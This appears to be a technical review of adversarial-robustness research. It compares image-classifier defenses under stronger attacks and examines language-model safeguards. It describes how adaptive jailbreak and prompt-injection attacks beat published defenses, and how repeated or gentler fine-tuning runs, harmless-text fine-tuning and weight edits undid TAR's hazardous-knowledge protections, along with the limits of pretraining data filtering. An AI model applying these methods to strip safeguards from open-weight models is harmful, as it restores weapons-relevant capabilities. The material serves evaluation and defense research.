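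Progress in smoothing supports this last point. The denoising method of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only about six points and has 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. If the unprotected classifier is wrong on every attacked image, the smoothed one is more accurate overall once attackers alter about 8% of inputs, although its certificates cover only very small changes.

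The reply justifies using certificates in research and as one test among several, but it doesn't show that a certified model is the best choice for a given application. That depends on whether small changes are among the attacker's easiest options, which a model's owner can learn only by studying the likely attackers.

### Broken claims and mistaken inferences

The rounding attacks disproved certificates from verifiers and smoothing procedures by finding adversarial examples within the certified distance. For honestly trained networks, the practical damage is probably small. A certificate at a fixed ε can fail only if the correct class's lead is close to the size of the rounding error. Jia and Rinard had to darken their images to make the lead that small, so their attack did not lower the published certified accuracy on the original test images. But if the network's supplier is dishonest,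 an unsound certificate may be worthless, as the hidden backdoor showed.

Ghiasi and colleagues showed that a certified label can be wrong and that a certified image may not be genuine. They did not disprove any stated claim, because their changes were outside the threat model. The objection to ℓp certificates also leaves the proofs intact, since it is only that resistance to small changes does not imply security in use.

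## Which features separate the surviving image defenses from the broken ones

The AutoAttack survey by Croce and Hein compares the robust accuracy that papers reported for 49 deterministic models with the models' accuracy under AutoAttack. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Half of the other 36 lost 2.9 points or less.

### Losses by type of defense

Grouped by main idea, the models compare as follows:

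| Main idea | Models | Median loss (points) | Range | Lost more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD adversarial training | 9 | 4.0 | 0.9 to 9.2 | 0 |
| Faster adversarial training | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 to 5.8 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with extra images or pretraining | 5 | 2.5 | 0.3 to 5.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with another loss or attack | 8 | 2.7 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with attacks that stop early | 4 | 3.5 | 0.1 to 23.0 | 1 |
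| Adversarial training with altered labels | 4 | 30.8 | 24.0 to 40.0 | 4 |
| A new penalty, layer or ensemble | 13 | 15.2 | 0.0 to 64.3 | 8 |
| Certified training | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 0 |

Some papers combine several ideas, so classifying a few of them required judgement. The printed accuracy loss for one certified model is 2.42 points, but this report uses 1.05, calculated from the accuracies in the same row.

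Twelve of the 13 large losses come from defenses that alter the labels or add new penalties, layers or ensembles. Plain adversarial training has no large losses, but the robust accuracy of one early-stopped model on CIFAR-100 fell from a reported 28.1% to 18.95%, a drop of about a third.

### Threat models and costs

A precise threat model did not separate the survivors from the failures. Athalye and colleagues attacked each 2018 defense within the limits its own paper had set, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same with the thirteen later ones. Stating the limits made failures easier to prove, because outsiders knew what would count as a break.

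Whether a defense's training covered its stated threat model mattered more. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on ℓ∞ changes, and only their claim of robustness to those changes held.

Giving up clean accuracy didn't guarantee robustness either. k-Winners-Take-All had low clean accuracy and still failed. So did a network by Pang and colleagues that combined a new loss with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 80.89%, and its robust accuracy fell by 11.52 points under stronger attacks.

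Other broken defenses needed a lot of computation. One of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues studied, "The Odds are Odd", flags an image as adversarial if adding noise changes the class scores in an unusual way. Its most computationally intensive version runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% for attacks at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its class scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught none of these images. Randomized smoothing also needs thousands of noisy copies, but it uses them to compute a certificate.

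### High clean accuracy as a warning sign

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and nine had a clean accuracy above 88%. Eight of those nine were trained without extra images, and their robust accuracy was more than 15 points lower than originally reported. The ninth, which Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra images, dropped only 2.97 points. Among the 16 models below 88%, only the one by Pang and colleagues dropped more than 10 points.

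The likely reason is that robust training at this budget lowered clean accuracy unless the designers had much more data. A model that kept its clean accuracy without that extra data had probably trained against a weaker attack, or against none. Five of the eight used a softened form of adversarial training. Four altered the labels, and the fifth stopped each training attack once the loss reached a set level.

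*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains why such models looked robust. An attacker can lower the correct class's score or raise a wrong class's score, and PGD follows the sum of the two gradients. If one gradient is much larger, it determines the direction. Suppose moving an input to the right quickly lowers the correct class's score, which then levels off while still the highest. Moving it to the left slowly raises a wrong class's score until it is the highest. PGD follows the larger gradient to the right and misses the successful attack on the left.

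Label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class, tends to create this imbalance. It makes the scores of the wrong classes similar and flattens their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Under their own attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
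| PGD adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD adversarial training, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

One attack spends its first 20 steps on only one of the two scores and the other 80 on both. It showed that the apparent gain of almost six points from label smoothing was not real. One of the models with altered labels kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD, 45.07% under this attack, and about 36% under AutoAttack.

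The 88% threshold applies only to this dataset, budget and period. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an adversarially trained network with 90.83% clean accuracy lost only 0.87 points. Since then, training on synthetic images has raised the clean accuracy of the best robust models at a budget of 8/255 to above 93%.

### Training against a strong attack

Training directly against a strong attack explains more of the survivals and failures than any other feature. Plain adversarial training does this and has held up. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net were also trained against attacks, but those attacks were apparently too weak, and the defenses were later broken.

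It is hard to tell from a training recipe whether the attack used in training is strong enough. Mądry and colleagues' networks trained on single-step attacks had no robustness to PGD, a multi-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter's fast version of adversarial training also takes a single gradient step, but from a random starting point, and its network kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model. The number of steps therefore matters less than how close the attack comes to the worst case, and checking this requires a stronger attack.

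A robustness claim can also hold without adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized the curvature of the loss instead, and AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of their two CIFAR-10 models by only 2.90 and 2.60 points, to 38.50% and 33.70%. Both models were still less robust than Mądry and colleagues'.

### Usable gradients

AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD with different losses, which should give similar results if a model's gradients are informative. Among the 16 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 that lost less than 10 points, the two results were within four points of each other for 15 models and differed by 8.4 points for the other. Of the nine that lost more, seven had a difference of over 13 points, and the other two had less than 10% accuracy under both versions.

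Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is an exception to this pattern. It kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 41.16% under the other, a clear case of gradient masking, yet its published figure of 43.17% fell by only 2.95 points. A robustness claim for a model with masked gradients can be accurate if the model's designers measured it with an attack that gets around the masking.

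The more familiar sign of gradient masking is that a gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks, but this sign worked poorly on these models. Of the 12 colour-image models with large losses, only k-Winners-Take-All showed it. All eight MNIST models with losses below 10 points also showed it.

### Proofs, simplicity, open weights and modest claims

Only a proof guarantees that a claim will hold, barring errors in the arithmetic or software. But a claim can hold without one, since most of the 36 models with smaller losses had no proof.

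Simple defenses are easier to test, but they aren't necessarily robust. PGD training, which survived, produces an ordinary network that anyone can attack directly. Label smoothing and thermometer encoding are also simple, but adaptive attacks broke them. Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser survived even though it isn't simple.

Complexity can hide trivial weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that combined three networks, four scoring terms and random sampling. Its MNIST version misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Another defense took the exponential of each output and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and removing them was enough to break the defense.

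Public weights were about as common among the failures as among the survivors. Of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, eight of the nine with large losses had public weights, compared with 12 of the other 16. Openness still makes testing faster. According to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as evaluating them.

Defenses with modest claims have a mixed record. In the same group of 25 models, six of the ten with a claimed robust accuracy of at least 55% lost more than 10 percentage points. None of the ten with claims between 40% and 55% lost that much, but three of the five with claims below 40% did. The lowest claimed accuracy, 15.5%, fell to 0.26%. Cascade adversarial training had a similarly low claimed accuracy, which held because it was measured with a strong attack.

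### Testing the evaluation

The quality of the designers' own attack therefore matters in both training and testing. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines list ways to check it, including looking for the usual signs of gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack steps should make no further difference, and attacks tailored to the defense should beat all others on each image. Designers should also test a model with attacks they didn't use to train it.

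Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' defense does not meet every item. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overstate the robustness of their defenses.

One item suggests building a model that is broken on purpose and checking that the attack succeeds on it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a general test:

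1. Take a test image and make, in most cases, 999 randomly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget and one copy at its very edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has two classes. Train this layer to put the edge copy in one class and the original image and all the other copies in the other.
3. Run the designers' attack on the modified network, starting from the original image. The edge copy is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find it or another one.
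4. Repeat this for 512 images. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them and clearly beats random guessing.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published evaluations, all of which had overstated robustness, and it flagged 11. Two of those 11 defenses had not been broken before. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, for which the original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the test's cases. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The new attack passed the test on every image, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

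The other defense was a detector of adversarial examples, and its designers had tested it with an attack that didn't target the detector. An attack on both the detector and the classifier reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Of the two weak evaluations that passed, one used an attack that pushed each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this bug because the modified networks make no mistakes on the original images. In the other case, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

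Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Failing it shows only that the evaluation provides little evidence, not that the defense is weak. Four of the later attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses they targeted.

### Limits of the comparison

The drops in robust accuracy measure how far a paper overstated its result, not how robust its model is. One CIFAR-10 model lost 2.45 points and ended with 34.95% robust accuracy, while another lost 23.96 points and ended with 36.64%.

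There are also few independent successes, because 29 of the 36 models with smaller losses use some form of adversarial training and several come from the same papers. These models are strong evidence for adversarial training but weak evidence about which of its features matter. The survey also leaves out defenses whose designers did not reply or could not provide a model.

Several of the patterns described here, such as the 88% threshold and the agreement between the two versions of PGD, come from the same data they explain, so they would need testing on new defenses before anyone could rely on them.

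Many researchers attacked Mądry and colleagues' models over several years, while many of the other defenses have faced little outside testing beyond AutoAttack. This difference may not matter much for variants of adversarial training. When Ma and colleagues ran their own set of attacks on 17 such models, the results were never more than 0.40 points below AutoAttack's. But it can matter a great deal for unusual designs. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, for example, withstood AutoAttack far better than it withstood an adaptive attack.

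### A later check on language models

Defenses for language models provide a partial check on these lessons from image classifiers, because researchers designed them years later. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses meant to stop people from getting harmful answers or from hijacking a model through instructions hidden in the text it reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

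Three of the defenses trained the model on examples of attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and robustness improved meaningfully only when the attacks were optimized during training. But another broken defense trained its detector with a min-max objective, so that objective alone is not enough.

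Near-optimal attacks are also much harder to find for text than for images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for changes to an image better than any person could, but human attackers still beat the automated methods against language models in this study. On a selected subset of scenarios, human attackers succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who trains a language model against today's automated attacks may therefore be training it against weak ones.

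### Features to look for in other defenses

These features are worth checking in any defense, including ones that have nothing to do with images:

- A proof covers the stated threat model, or training used an attack close to the strongest one possible, run afresh as the model changed.
- Stronger attacks do steadily more damage and then level off, and different kinds of attack give similar results.
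- The designers' attack can find a weakness that someone has planted on purpose.
- The defense beats its own simplest component, such as plain adversarial training, when both face attacks of equal strength.
- The claim states a number, a budget and what the attacker knows, and the number comes from an adaptive attack.
- The designers report what the defense costs. If similar defenses all have a cost and this one seems to have none, there should be an explanation, such as more training data.
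- People outside the team have had the weights and code and have made a serious attempt to break the defense.

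## TAR: adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning

Attacks on image classifiers change the model's input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can also change the model itself, which is called tampering. Attackers usually want to make the model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, or to restore knowledge the developer tried to remove. The standard method is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new data. A few steps are enough to remove ordinary refusal training.

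A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs and block abusive users. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that these controls are useless once users have the weights. The developer also cannot patch copies already downloaded. The safeguard therefore has to be in the weights from the start and withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a form of adversarial training that simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that they fail.

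### The tampering threat model

Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the weights in any way but has limited computation, for example enough to fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). They exclude attackers who could use a large share of the computation that the original training took, since those attackers could train an unprotected model of their own.

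The developer wants a model that is safe on release, stays safe after an attack, and is still useful. Without the last condition, the problem would be trivial, because replacing the weights with random noise would permanently remove all dangerous knowledge.

The main experiments apply TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, to remove knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests for expert knowledge close to the dangerous material with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. A successful defense keeps the attacker's score near 25%, the score expected from random guessing. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, measures the model's ordinary ability.

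### How TAR works

TAR begins with a safeguard called random mapping, which trains the model to turn hazardous text into random internal values, while ordinary training on harmless text preserves its other abilities. Fine-tuning easily removes this safeguard. For biosecurity, random mapping lowered the WMDP score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

The second phase repeats the following loop 750 times:

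1. Pick one of six simulated attacks, which differ in their data and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune the current model with that attack for 64 steps.
3. At regular points along the way, measure the tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attack did not use. This loss is low if the attacked model is still useless on such text.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss, and go back to the weights from before the attack.
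5. Compute the gradient of a second loss, which preserves ordinary ability. It penalizes poor predictions on harmless text and any drift of the model's internal values from those it had at the start of this phase.
6. Update the original weights using both gradients.

The objective resembles that of PGD adversarial training:

PGD training: min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

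TAR: min over θ of λ₁ · E over attacks in A [ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here A is the list of simulated attacks, attack(θ) is the weights after an attack, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss and L_retain is the loss that preserves ordinary ability. For biosecurity, λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 1. PGD training minimizes the loss under the worst change in S, whereas TAR minimizes the average loss over a short list of attacks. TAR also needs L_retain because a model with no abilities would have a low tamper-resistance loss.

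Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that rewards high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its prediction evenly over all possible next words. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacks failed at all 64 steps. The more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss, had raised the attacker's loss only in the first few steps of fine-tuning, after which the attack recovered.

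Computing the exact gradient in step 4 would require differentiating through all 64 updates of the attack, because the attacked weights depend on the original ones. This is impractical for a model of this size, so TAR treats the change made by the attack as fixed. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

PGD training uses the same shortcut, and Danskin's theorem partly justifies it there because the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. The theorem doesn't apply to TAR, where the attacker stops after 64 steps and works on a different loss. Suppose a model has one weight, the attacker wants it to be zero, and each step halves its distance from zero. After ten steps, raising the starting weight by 1 raises the final weight by only about 0.001. The shortcut treats that increase as 1, so it exaggerates the defender's influence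 about a thousandfold. The evidence that TAR works therefore has to come from experiments.

### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 28 fine-tuning attacks on each model. The attacks differed in their data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and length, and in whether they updated all the weights or only a small added set. The first published results were:

| Domain | WMDP, no defense | WMDP with TAR, before attacks | WMDP with TAR, average after attacks | Four simpler methods after attacks | MMLU, no defense | MMLU with TAR |
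|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2–60.1% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3–44.6% | 68.2% | 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4–40.6% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

Biosecurity is the most informative test because the undefended model scored highest there. In one experiment, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 fine-tuning steps, although the simulated attacks used in training lasted only 64.

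The paper reports that TAR lowered MMLU scores by 10 to 12 points, and compares this to the clean accuracy that image classifiers lose through adversarial training. It also reports that TAR failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small added set of weights.

A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, it gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, it gave harmful answers to 31.4%, more than twice the ordinary model's 14.7%.

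### The second-party evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR and another defense, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the image defenses. They attacked the released biosecurity model and used only fine-tuning, as the original tests had.

They first repeated three of the original attacks with the original code, running each one five times and shuffling the training data differently each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model. An attacker could therefore defeat TAR by running the same attack a few more times.

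The original tests missed this because a software library overrode the random seed, so repeated runs used the data in the same order. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that the orders in their tests were also among those used in TAR's adversarial training.

Other small changes also altered the result:

- With a standard, widely used fine-tuning program in place of the original one, the attacks succeeded more consistently.
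- A gentler learning-rate schedule made the attack succeed reliably with about the same amount of computation.
- Fine-tuning on harmless text alone restored most of the WMDP score. Such text could not have taught the model the missing knowledge, so TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.
- The first released model scored near 25% in the usual test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full written answers. This required no tampering at all.

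The success of the gentler schedule suggests that TAR worked by making fine-tuning unstable at the start, an effect much like gradient masking. In the original attacks, the first few updates produced enormous gradients and the loss jumped, which probably damaged the model too badly for later steps to repair. With smaller early updates, the loss fell smoothly to almost zero.

Qi and colleagues also criticized averaging results across attacks. Two of the 28 biosecurity attacks were parameter-efficient, and these largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be only 28%, even though an attacker could choose one of the two that worked. AutoAttack avoids this mistake by taking the worst result for each image.

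The loss of ordinary ability was also much larger than MMLU had suggested. These are scores for the retrained model that Tamirisa and colleagues released in October 2024:

| Test | No defense | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
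| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

MMLU misses much of this damage because the model only has to rank four given answers. When the model had to write its own answers, it often produced nonsense, even for questions such as "What is microbiology?"

RepNoise, which also pushes the internal values for harmful text towards random noise, failed in similar ways. At two of the three learning rates in its original tests, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the examples in the original test set also appeared in the training data.

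### The reply from TAR's authors

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings. In October 2024, they announced in their code repository that the supposedly harmless training data for the first model had contained hazardous material, and they released a retrained model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that using the chat format no longer revealed the hazardous knowledge in this model. They had also used the retrained model in their tests with repeated runs and gentler schedules, so correcting the data had not fixed the weaknesses found in those tests.

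The final version of the TAR paper, from February 2025, confirms that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. It reports that the defense holds consistently for 500 steps, and its abstract now describes resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning instead of "thousands". The new tests limited every attack to 500 steps and averaged three runs of each. The average WMDP biosecurity score after 26 attacks was 35.2%.

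The original claim of resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps did not hold. The narrower claim is harder to judge because Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, and none of the 26 attacks in the new tests used their gentler schedule. It is therefore unclear whether an attack with that schedule would also succeed within 500 steps.

### How strong the simulated attack was

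TAR has no proof of robustness, so its protection depends on the strength of the attacks used in training. Like PGD training, it reruns its attacks as the model changes, but those it used were far from the strongest available.

Repeated runs of PGD on the same image reach similar losses, but repeating a fine-tuning attack on TAR could raise the WMDP score from near 25% to above 60%. A single run is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, in both testing and training.

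All six simulated biosecurity attacks also began at their full learning rate. The model could meet the training objective by making large early updates destructive, without becoming resistant to an attacker who starts at a lower learning rate. Thermometer encoding had failed for a similar reason.

An experiment in the TAR paper had already shown how narrow the protection could be. An early version of TAR was not trained against a two-stage attack that used both harmless and hazardous text, and this attack raised the WMDP score to 58.7%. Adding a short form of the attack to the training lowered the score to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. But attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses after release, when developers can no longer patch the model.

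### What plays the part of ε

The closest equivalent to ε is the number of fine-tuning steps, but it limits the attacker much less precisely. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 defines exactly which images the attacker may submit, and PGD can search that set directly. A limit of 1,000 steps leaves the data, learning rate, schedule and batch size open. It doesn't fix the amount of computation either, since Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attacks took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a nearly sixfold difference.

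Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined threat model to the rating of a safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. TAR's step limit corresponds to the 15 minutes, but its threat model doesn't specify the attacker's tools.

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained TAR against simulated attacks of only 64 steps, but in the first version of their paper they claimed it resisted attacks of as many as 5,000. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested their CIFAR-10 model at the same ε. Lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps did keep the attacker's loss high for longer, but each extra step adds computation to every training update.

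Running more fine-tuning steps also costs the attacker little. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200, or about $10 for 500 steps at the same rate. The post also notes a lack of rigorous studies on how the required number of steps grows with model size.

Fine-tuning is also only one kind of tampering. In a 2024 talk about TAR, Mazeika, one of its developers, defined weight tampering as any attack that edits the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own refusal version of TAR with only 4 to 16 simulated steps. After fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers 50.4% of the time, and an undefended model did so 76.6% of the time. An edit to the weights that required no fine-tuning raised the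 defended model's rate to 83.0%. The defense also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

### The remaining features

The original attacks broke four simpler safeguards. This showed that they could restore hidden knowledge in general, but not that they could do so in a model whose early training steps were unstable. The designers could have tested this directly by building a model that kept all its hazardous knowledge but became unstable under fine-tuning, then checking whether their attacks recovered it.

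TAR also seemed to do much better than random mapping alone, its simplest component, scoring 35.2% after attacks compared with 61.6%. But the best runs of Qi and colleagues' attacks raised TAR's score above 60% too. They did not attack random mapping by itself, so it is unclear how much of TAR's advantage remains.

High clean accuracy had been a warning sign among the image defenses. TAR did not show that sign, since it caused a large loss of ordinary ability from the start. But as with k-Winners-Take-All, the loss did not bring robustness.

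Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR's code and models within a week of the paper, which made the defense easier to test. Qi and colleagues published their results about four months later.

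## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

TAR, the defense trained against simulated fine-tuning, only hid the model's dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning on harmless text brought most of it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous subject at all. They removed text about it before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text.

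Deep Ignorance reports that the resulting models resist up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fine-tuning on the missing subject, biology related to biological weapons, with no visible loss of unrelated ability. As in the tests of TAR, the researchers used a relatively harmless proxy for the dangerous material.

### Two filters

The first filter searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject, then kept only those that were much rarer in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of the web documents passed this filter.

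The second filter is ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads each flagged document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a low threshold, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deep Ignorance combines the filters in two main ways. The "strong filter" uses only the word list and removes every document it flags, including 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million. The "weak filter" treats the web documents the same way, but in a final phase of training on selected text, it uses the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

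On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share must be higher on the open web, where unwanted documents are much rarer.

### The models and the knowledge tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. They repeated some documents in the filtered models' training data to reach the same total. They compared these models with an unfiltered model of the same design, so the removed text was the main difference. Such comparisons are rare because few researchers can afford to train a language model twice.

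Deep Ignorance measured the unwanted knowledge with the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the multiple-choice test also used for TAR. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the paper added two stricter versions. One drops the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices. The other, called a cloze test, never shows the four answers together, and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

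| Model | WMDP, stricter multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze test, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from exam technique and some from knowledge that got past the filters.

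Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. It scored only about 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions and 11 above chance on the cloze test, and filtering could remove no more than that lead. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore cannot show how well filtering would work on a model with enough knowledge to be dangerous.

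### The fine-tuning attacks

O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks, each of which fine-tuned for two full passes (305 million tokens) on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers had collected on the unwanted subject. Two attacks updated all the weights, and two trained only a small set of added weights.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small added weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal values unrelated to the original ones. Before any tampering, it did about as well as filtering. Under fine-tuning, the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

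This last result is good evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model rather than hiding it, because harmless text can uncover knowledge that a model already has but can't teach it about pathogens. The collapse of circuit breaking is also a check on the attacks, since it shows that they can recover hidden knowledge when it exists.

Filtering did worse in one of the comparisons. An attack that altered the model's activations instead of its weights was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for answering questions in that format.

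To show how their fine-tuning compared with earlier work, they listed the largest attacks in ten other studies that tried to extract this kind of biological knowledge. Four of the studies stopped after 8 to 20 steps. The longer attacks came from Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, from Qi and colleagues, who broke it, and from four other teams: Łucki and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Muhamed and colleagues. The last column below multiplies the batch size (the number of examples per step) by the number of steps:

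| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
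| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The figures are maximums across each study's experiments, so for the earlier studies the last column is an upper limit. O'Brien and colleagues ran ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed only about 2.5 times as many examples, because their batches were smaller. Their attack was still the largest on the list in both steps and examples.

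But a long attack isn't necessarily a strong one, and Qi and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps to break TAR. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for all four attacks and plot the average result instead of the best. They say they tuned their attacks as well as they could, and that other attacks would probably extract more. They also set no score at which the defense would count as broken, so "resists up to 10,000 steps" is open to interpretation.

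### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the matching abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The team notes that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

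Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge, not for behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small share of documents but can pick up a general tendency from almost any text.

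Enough further training will also defeat the method, because filtering changes the model's training data but not how it learns. An attacker can continue the pretraining by fine-tuning the model on the missing papers, which are easier to learn from because the model already has English and general biology. Its resistance therefore depends on how much text it takes to learn the subject, and that can be very little compared with pretraining. The 305 million tokens in the attack are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model.

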